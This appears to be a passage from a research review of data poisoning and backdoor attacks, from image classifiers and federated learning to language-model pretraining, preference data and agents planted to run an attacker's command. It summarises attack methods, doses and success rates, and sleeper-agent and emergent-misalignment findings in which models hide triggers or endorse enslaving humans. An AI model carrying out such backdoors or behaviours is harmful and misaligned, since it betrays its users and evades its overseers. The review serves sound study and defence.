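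Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss for the attacker's chosen label falls at each training step if the gradients are aligned and the steps are small enough. They could not prove that the gradients stay aligned. The attacker matches them on one finished model trained on clean data, whereas the victim's parameters start at random and change throughout training. In practice, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and turned negative when training on clean data.

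In a test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the attack altered 1% of the 50,000 training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. It succeeded 90% of the time against an 18-layer network trained from scratch. In the same test, feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%.

The attack's success depended on anticipating how the victim would train the model. Many developers randomly crop, shift and mirror images during training, a practice called data augmentation. In another test, the attack worked every time without augmentation but only 32.5% of the time with it. When the attacker applied the same random changes while crafting the poison, the success rate rose to 91.25%.

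Gradient matching was also fast enough to use on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Altering 0.05% of the images, by at most eight brightness levels per pixel, fooled a newly trained network 80% of the time. Crafting the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. In these tests, though, the attacker knew the type of network. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded one poisoned dataset, with more visible alterations of up to 32 brightness levels, to a Google service that trains models of undisclosed design. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all five.

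### Backdoors

These targeted attacks all aim at an image chosen in advance, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker choose any input later by adding a trigger to it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The dishonest trainer can change anything about the training, but the attack consists mainly of copying some training images, adding the trigger to the copies and giving them false labels.

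With handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of images with the trigger. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above a normal network's, so a customer who tested one on clean images would have had no reason to reject it.

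They then trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the detector classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on the design. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a normal detector. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office after they put a yellow Post-it note on the sign.

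A network can learn such a rare pattern without getting worse at anything else because the clean data give it no reason not to. Consider a linear classifier with one extra input, $s$, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be its weight. Training changes $v$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i \ell'_i\, s_i$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes with the classifier's score. Every clean example has $s_i = 0$ and drops out of the sum. The poison samples alone determine $v$, so with enough training it grows until they receive the attacker's label, and it has no effect on inputs without the trigger. A neural network has to construct its own version of $s$ from the pixels. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present.

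A backdoor could survive retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a normal detector retrained in the same way. The surviving backdoor caused errors much less reliably than the original.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling training. The attacker in their experiments could only add images to the training set of a face-recognition system, and could not see the model or the other images. The clean data consisted of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people.

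In the simplest version, the attacker added five slightly noisy copies of one photograph, labelled with another person's name. In all ten runs, the system then identified every new noisy copy as that person. To let anyone impersonate the victim, the attacker pasted a pair of purple sunglasses onto various faces and labelled them all with the victim's name. With 57 poison samples, this attack succeeded around 90% of the time, and different glasses did not set off the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing backdoors, reproduced the sunglasses attack with a success rate of 100%. The poison rate of about 0.01% understates the attack, because the average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 pictures, so 57 poison samples would make up about a tenth of the images under the victim's name.

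Fainter triggers were less reliable. When Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the training images at 20% opacity, 57 samples were still enough for the purple sunglasses, but a large pair of black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time. With 577 samples, every pair they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also photographed five friends from five angles wearing real glasses, and tested each person on a system whose poison samples included photographs of the other four. With sunglasses and 40 poison samples, the systems always mistook two of the five for the victim. For the other three, the attack's success rate stayed below 100%, even with 200 samples.

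### Models trained on images and captions

Classifiers like these learn from a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned instead from pictures on the web and their accompanying text. One network turns images into lists of numbers, and another does the same for text. Contrastive training makes the lists similar for an image and its caption and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, the user compares its list with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest description.

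Nobody reviews the captions, so an attacker can mislabel an image by posting it with a misleading description. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired a target image with several different captions about something else. The variety matters because training can reduce the loss by changing how the model represents either the image or the caption, and only a change to the image's representation helps the attacker. With many different captions, it is easier for training to change how the model represents the one image.

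With three poisoned samples among three million, the model gave the target image the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible, 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 poisoned samples succeeded 20% of the time. For a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a small checkered patch, covering about 0.5% of the picture, on 300 images out of three million. The patch then produced the attacker's label about half the time. They noted that earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers had typically needed to poison about 1% of the data.

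They also varied the size of the dataset and the model, and measured the backdoor's strength by how similarly the model represented different images that carried the patch. With 300 poison samples, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or three million. With 75 samples, it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million images. Larger models were easier to poison. The backdoor never took hold in a model with one million parameters, sometimes did with five million, and always did with 30 million.

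Later work extends the attack to text. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes a backdoor in which a trigger in a search phrase makes the model retrieve images of the attacker's choice. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) considers poisoned images the more practical threat in data from the web. It also notes that an attacker can keep the captions accurate by choosing images whose captions already mention the desired label and adding only the trigger.

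### Federated learning

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to some of the participants, such as phones that use it to suggest words as people type. Each phone trains the model on its own text, and the server averages the results.

Averaging weakens an attack that relies on poisoned data alone, since the updates from honest participants dilute the backdoor. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a participant can overcome this by scaling up its change to the model. Suppose the current model is $G$, $m$ participants take part in the round, and the attacker wants to replace $G$ with a backdoored model $X$. If the model has nearly finished training, the honest participants return something close to $G$. The attacker submits $G + m(X - G)$, so the average of all $m$ submissions is approximately $X$.

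Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a backdoor on a model that predicted the next word in posts from the discussion site Reddit and was trained with 80,000 participants. The backdoor made the model complete certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice. An attacker who controlled the model updates needed eight malicious participants to make the backdoor work half the time, while one who could only poison training data needed 400. Controlling the updates is model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

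A magnified update should stand out if the server inspects it, but some federated systems encrypt individual updates to protect privacy, so the server can read only their total. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained backdoored models to evade several kinds of detector, in case a server did inspect the updates.

### A common benchmark

By 2020 there were many attacks with high reported success rates, and a survey of 28 organisations had found that they worried more about data poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested whether the results held up. They first re-created the original conditions of four attacks and obtained success rates of 69% to 92%. Then they changed one condition at a time:

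- With a standard training procedure that included data augmentation, feature collision fell from 92% to 51%. The convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with poison samples, fell from 88% to 19%.
- When the victim used a different type of network from the one the attacker had prepared for, feature collision, convex polytope and one of the backdoor attacks all fell below 20%.
- When the target image was a mirror image of the one the attacker had used, feature collision worked 7% of the time. An attacker who wants a camera to misread a real car cannot know exactly what picture it will take.

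Some of the original tests used only one pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes, and success varied greatly between pairs. Some "clean-label" images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested all the attacks under the same conditions. The attacker could poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and change each pixel by at most eight brightness levels. In the transfer tests, the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. In the other tests, the victim trained a network from scratch. For these, the attacker designed the poisoned images for one type of network, and the result is an average over three types. The table gives success rates in percent.

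| Attack | Original conditions | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26 |

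Bullseye polytope refines convex polytope by placing the target at the centre of the poison samples. The clean-label backdoor distorts images so that the network relies on the trigger to classify them. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses a form of feature collision to keep the trigger out of the training images.

Only gradient matching had much success against networks trained from scratch, with a rate of 26%. Geiping and colleagues measured a slightly higher rate for it on the same benchmark, 30%, and raised this to 41% by preparing the poison on all three types of network. Even a 26% success rate is a serious problem for a victim, but an attacker who cannot inspect the trained model would not know whether the poison had worked.

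The benchmark tests only image classifiers, and only attacks with correct labels and small alterations. It therefore does not cast doubt on BadNets, the sunglasses backdoor or the attacks on CLIP, in which false labels or captions make the attacker's task much easier. Researchers had by then also built backdoors for text classifiers, with a particular sequence of characters as the trigger, but the benchmark does not cover these.

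Schwarzschild and colleagues also objected to the usual practice of comparing attacks by poison rate. When they held the rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set, the attacks' success rates changed, and so did their ranking. An attack's success with 1% of 2,500 images poisoned is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work with 1% of 50,000, let alone 1% of a web crawl.

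## Experiments on the pretraining data of language models

Most early experiments on poisoning large language models fine-tuned finished models on bad examples, because pretraining is expensive. But outsiders can tamper with the web text used in pretraining more easily than with fine-tuning data. In three later studies, researchers pretrained their own models on poisoned text to find out how much poison an attack needs and whether its effects survive post-training on clean data.

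### Four attacks at a poison rate of 0.1%

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted poison at random positions, making up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot by training it further on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

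The researchers tried four attacks, each on separate models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its whole prompt (which might include a company's private instructions), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to favour one side in 100 comparisons, half between rival products and half about facts, such as whether California is larger than Texas.

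The poison documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Every chatbot marks the turns of a conversation in its own format, which an outsider might not know in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the poison in the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format they used in post-training.

The gibberish backdoor survived all the post-training best. Its trigger still produced gibberish in up to 100% of responses, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, and in models with more than a billion parameters it leaked more of the prompt than a handcrafted attack extracted from clean models. The poisoned models' comparisons also shifted in the attacker's favour, even on questions that were not in the poisoned data.

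The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive post-training. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour, so the result is poor evidence that post-training would remove the same backdoor from a better model. They trained the models on only about 5% of the full dataset, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for a fully trained model of the same design.

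Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish backdoor at lower poison rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or one million tokens. But because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the experiment could not show whether a larger model trained on more text would need more poison.

### 250 documents at every size

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Under a common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, they use about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. If an attack required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens for that model, and more for larger models.

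Souly and colleagues tested whether the amount of poison has to grow. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poison documents, with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

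The attack was again the gibberish backdoor. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which is high when each token is improbable given the ones before it. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every combination by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poison documents had an average of 1,680 tokens, so the poison rate for the largest model was

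$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The poisoning rate was about 22 times as high for the 600-million-parameter model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, as for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, an attack on the largest model would have required roughly 155,000 poisoned documents.

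The two experiments agree when the poison is measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues failed with 168,000 tokens of poison and succeeded with 420,000. In the earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues succeeded with one million but had no clear success with 100,000.

Souly and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on how the poison was spread through training. To save money, they resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted the backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, success depended mainly on how many poison samples the model had been trained on. When a single batch contained many poison samples, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

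When the learning rate (the size of each update) was the same, a copy of Pythia that had already seen 142,000 batches of clean text learned the backdoor about as quickly as one that had seen 35,000. Clean training after the poison slowly weakened the backdoor. It also made the model less likely to react to strings that merely resembled the trigger, so an ordinary user would be less likely to activate the backdoor by accident.

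### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Mixing in 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poison samples for the attack success rate to pass 80%. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a dataset 100 times as large requires only about a sixth more poison samples to reach the same success rate, so "near-constant" is a fair description, although other formulas might fit the data about as well.

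The learning rate and the order of the training data mattered more. On the smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, 20 poison samples were enough at the highest learning rate, but the lowest rate, one-sixteenth as high, required 90. When all of Llama's poison samples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Mixing clean data with the poison gave much less protection.

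Souly and colleagues ran a small simulation of post-training, but did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining with a few hundred documents would survive realistic post-training. They took models with the German-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought the rate on Pythia close to zero. The simulation resembles safety training against a backdoor for harmful requests, because developers already train models to refuse those requests. They would have less reason to train against a planted behaviour that nobody had thought of.

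### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data would survive a full training pipeline. The backdoor was designed to make an agent issue a command that would run the attacker's software on the user's machine. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. This post-training included supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

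The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was a string that occurs naturally in file paths on a particular organisation's computers, so users could set off the backdoor without any further action by the attacker.

They also compared two kinds of poison. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. A declaration is ordinary prose, such as a technical note, stating that the trigger calls for that command.

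The declarations worked far better than the demonstrations. In the 4-billion-parameter agents, at a poison rate of 0.1%, their success rates with the ordinary trigger were 92.7% and 3.2%, respectively. With the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, since a real attacker would have many chances.

Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training, which consists largely of conversations, overwrites a planted habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a planted belief intact. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the two sets of poison differed in other ways. The declarations were written in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, and the declarations' greater variety might have helped the model apply the rule in new situations. The demonstrations also used conversation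 formats that the finished agent never encountered.

The success rate of declarations rose steeply with model size. The table gives success rates in percent after all post-training, at a poison rate of 0.1%, each averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Lowest and highest run | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
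| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 |

The success rates vary a lot between runs, especially for the two smaller models. They also vary between prompts. If every prompt gave the 1.7-billion-parameter agents a 10.9% chance of issuing the command on each attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time, not 52%. The attack must therefore work often on some prompts, or in some runs, and hardly ever in others.

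Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, including the same amount of poison, so the poison count and rate stayed constant and only the model size changed. Souly and colleagues used more training text for larger models, which lowered the poison rate while the count stayed the same. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to poison with the same data, but the table doesn't show whether count or rate matters more.

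Post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest agents, the success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before post-training it averaged only 30.2%, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks and reply. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught them this format, which made the backdoor more effective.

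A developer would have had little warning of the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without a trigger, and the clean agents never issued it.

The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues tested them on different tasks. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running something is a natural response. The rare trigger appeared in unrelated tasks, such as searching files, and the researchers had removed any requests to download or install software. The prompts without a trigger were also general computer tasks rather than set-up requests, so it is unclear how often a set-up request without the trigger would produce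 the attacker's command.

### Smaller doses

A poison rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in single runs. Like Souly and colleagues, they trained larger models on more text in these runs. The success rate after post-training was 0% at every model size.

However, the poison rates imply that Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues' 250. But even 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, had little effect. With the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Issuing an exact command in a suitable situation is probably harder to learn than writing gibberish, and these agents also had to retain the behaviour through post-training.

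The other small-dose results are too erratic to show a threshold. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Models of the middle size averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many poison documents. Each small-dose figure comes from one training run, and repeated runs at the higher dose differed widely.

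### False beliefs

Some attackers want to influence a model's answers without a backdoor. A company might want chatbots to recommend its printers, and a propagandist might want them to repeat a false claim. Such an attack needs no trigger and can affect any user who asks about the topic, but the poison has to compete with the clean data on that topic. Zhang and colleagues used the full 0.1% for their biased comparisons, which is about a million tokens of poison for each of the 100 pairs.

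Medical misinformation is a more worrying case. Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted false medical text written by AI into the Pile, a popular public training dataset, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work. They published the experiment in *Nature Medicine*, and AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarized it in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

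Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the team's main finding, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. Generating the 2,000 articles of misinformation cost five dollars. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the 4.8% as an increase in harmful responses to adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to elicit such responses. Neither account gives the starting rate, so the number of additional harmful answers is unclear.

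The dose of one million tokens in 100 billion was the same as the lowest one at which Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly worked. The two results can't be compared directly because the models and measures differ, but a 4.8% increase looks modest beside a backdoor that can turn nearly every response into gibberish. The increase could still do a great deal of harm if many patients relied on the model.

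False beliefs should be easier to discover than backdoors, because anyone who asks about the topic can see the answer. But standard tests can miss both. NYU Langone reports that the most popular medical benchmarks did not identify the poisoned models. The team therefore built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and the review reports that 81.3% of what the checker flagged was harmful.

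### Why the count can matter more than the rate

It seems odd that 250 documents could have the same effect in 260 billion tokens as in 12 billion. The explanation lies in how much of the clean text contradicts the poison. Suppose that $K$ clean documents and $m$ poison documents contain the same phrase, but the clean ones follow it with a true answer and the poison ones with a false answer. If the model gives the false answer a probability of $q$ and the true one $1-q$, its loss on these documents is

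$$-m\log q - K\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when

$$q = \frac{m}{m+K}$$

The total size of the dataset does not appear in this formula. Only documents that contain the phrase count.

A rare trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so $K$ is close to zero and $q$ is close to 1, however large the dataset is. Similarly, when the linear classifier had an extra input for the trigger, that input's weight depended only on the poison samples. For a false claim about a familiar topic, $K$ grows with the dataset. Suppose one clean document in ten million answers a certain question, always correctly, and an attacker plants 250 false answers. In a dataset of 100 million documents, the false answers outnumber the true ones by 250 to 10, and $q$ is 96%. In a dataset of ten billion, there are 1,000 true answers, and $q$ falls to 20%.

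The number of poisoned documents should matter most for backdoors with a rare trigger. For false beliefs, the poison's share of the text on the topic matters most, and it can be high even if the poison is a tiny share of the whole dataset. If clean text about vaccines made up 0.01% of a dataset, poison equal to 0.001% of the dataset would be about a tenth as much as the clean text on vaccines. Obscure topics should be the easiest to poison because there is little clean text about them.

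The formula assumes that a model fits its data perfectly, which real training doesn't achieve. It implies that a single poison document could plant a backdoor, but 100 documents failed to do so. Each document changes the parameters only slightly, so the model needs a certain number of them to learn the link between the trigger and the behavior. Clean text can also weaken this link, even if it doesn't mention the trigger, because the model uses many of the same parameters for everything it writes. That would explain why the German-switching backdoor faded slowly during clean training. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may partly offset this dilution by learning more from each example.

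The formula also does not predict which trigger will work best. Hu and colleagues had much more success with an ordinary trigger than with a rare one, even though the ordinary trigger should face more competition from clean text. The set-up requests may explain the difference.

These results are consistent with the malicious-noise bound, which concerns a model's average error over all inputs. At a poison rate of 0.00016%, a good learning algorithm could produce a model with very low average error that is still wrong on every input containing the trigger, because such inputs are so rare.

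### Frontier models

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5, about 40 times as many. In that much text, 250 documents of the same length would make up roughly 0.000004%. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the pretraining data grew 43-fold, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so it might well stay nearly constant over another 40-fold increase. But this extrapolation is based on results for the gibberish backdoor before post-training.

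Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter agents, because the attack's success rate was still rising with model size. But they tested only three sizes, and developers train frontier models differently. Many developers now add a stage after pretraining that concentrates on high-quality text, and its effect on poison is unknown. Hu and colleagues also used only 200 tasks for reinforcement learning, each solved in a single step, so their results don't show whether a backdoor would survive long training on complex tasks.

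The planted behaviours were also simple. Hu and colleagues' agents had to reproduce a fixed command. The researchers did not test whether poison could teach an agent to adapt an attack to the machine it was using, or to add subtle security flaws to whatever program it was editing. Other attacks may be harder to find in the data. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model to respond to certain prompts without including those prompts in the training text, so searching the data for a known trigger would not uncover it.

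Developers could answer some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check which remain in the finished model. Developers could then use the same backdoors to test detection tools.

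## Experiments on fine-tuning, preference and distillation data

Anyone can post text on the web, but fewer people can add to the data that developers use after pretraining. They include contractors, chatbot users, volunteers who contribute to public datasets, and customers who fine-tune a model through its developer's service. Anyone who controls a model whose outputs train other models can also add to this data.

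Developers have often invited these contributions. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that users had typed into its website. When Anthropic collected preference data in 2022, the contractor who wrote a prompt also chose the better of two answers to it, according to Rando and Tramèr (2023) in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*.

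A poison sample probably has more effect in fine-tuning, preference or distillation data than on the web. The contributor can use the finished model's conversation format, which a web attacker has to guess, and there is less later training on clean data to weaken the effect. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that instruction datasets are also small compared with pretraining text, though Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that the amount of clean data matters little. However, a contractor or a paying customer is easier to trace than someone who posts an anonymous web page.

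### Instruction data

Wan and colleagues tried to make models treat any text that mentioned a certain film character as positive. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, poisoned five of them, and tested the models on 13 other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. After training with 100 negative texts labeled "positive", about 2% of the data, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that named the character. When the poison samples had correct labels, the rate was 55.6% with 100 samples and 77.6% with 400.

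The clean-label version depended on choosing the right texts. In a simple classifier that adds up word weights, a text with the label "positive" raises the weight of the character's name in proportion to

$$\frac{x}{1+e^{s}}$$

where $x$ is the number of times the name appears and $s$ is the text's current score for being positive. The best poison therefore repeats the name and otherwise sounds negative. Wan and colleagues used a language model to search for such texts, and mostly found lukewarm reviews that were only just positive.

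In a second attack, they tried to make the name disrupt every task, including translation and summarising. The variety of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of poison samples. With 756 poison samples in two training tasks, adding the name to a test input lowered scores by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for a clean model. With the same number of samples spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. Larger models were more vulnerable to the first attack but not to this one, in which the largest model lost 25 points and the smallest lost 37.

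Later attacks need no fixed trigger phrase. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that uses a biblical style as the trigger. The attack rewrites instructions in that style and leaves the responses unchanged.

### Preference data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest contractor who writes harmful requests containing a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, adding the word to any harmful request makes the chatbot comply.

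Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On test pairs containing the trigger word, it rated the safer answer higher only 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on other pairs did not fall. But the chatbot learned the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,000, were poisoned. A backdoor limited to one topic, murder, needed 3%. A contractor can only rank answers, not write them, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reinforce it.

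Training for two passes at 3% also planted the general backdoor, but it was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though the two passes used more poisoned prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poison rate matters more than the count. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for other kinds of training. However, Rando and Tramèr did not vary the size of the dataset, so their experiment is a weak test of whether rate or count matters more.

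### Safety training and the second dose

Whether safety training removes a backdoor seems to depend on both the backdoor and the training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Because the researchers controlled the training, the experiment provides evidence about how persistent backdoors are, but not about how easily an outsider could plant one.

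In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that preference training on clean data disabled a backdoor. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these refusals (90 examples) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero after clean preference training, both with direct preference optimisation and with reinforcement learning using a reward model.

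Both methods trained the models to give harmless answers, so they worked directly against the backdoor, whereas Hu and colleagues' post-training did not target the command they had planted.

The backdoor came back when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned a little of the preference data with the same trigger. The table gives results for the smallest model after direct preference optimisation.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
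|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare poisoning 1.5% of the data in one stage with splitting that 1.5% over two stages, but the two stages' datasets differ greatly in size. In the split attack, 0.5% of the refusals is about 22 examples, and 1% of the preference data is about 425 pairs if the dataset had about 42,500, as Rando and Tramèr's version of it did. The split attack would then use about 450 poison samples and the single-stage attack about 640, so splitting reduces the number of samples by more than the percentages suggest.

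With a reward model, poisoning only 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data or only 5% of the preference data did not work. The poisoned preference data had almost no effect on a model with clean fine-tuning, but it restored the backdoor in larger models that had learned it from the poisoned refusals. In the smallest model, even the combination failed. Rando and Tramèr, however, planted a backdoor with 5% of the preference data. They also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, but they say the attack works without this, so the two papers' findings conflict.

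A clean round of direct preference optimisation between the two poisoned training stages largely prevented the backdoor from returning. Attackers who act separately may also gain little from each other's poisoning. When the two stages used different triggers, the later trigger dominated, and the earlier one had no measurable effect after reinforcement learning. The danger comes mainly from one attacker, or a coordinated group, with access to both datasets. Some developers replace the reward model with automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct, which leaves no preference labels to poison.

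### Emergent misalignment

The poison samples in all these attacks demonstrate the behaviour that the attacker wants, but training on one narrow kind of bad example can change a model much more broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and call it emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), they describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with responses that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, such as recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, the rate was about 50%.

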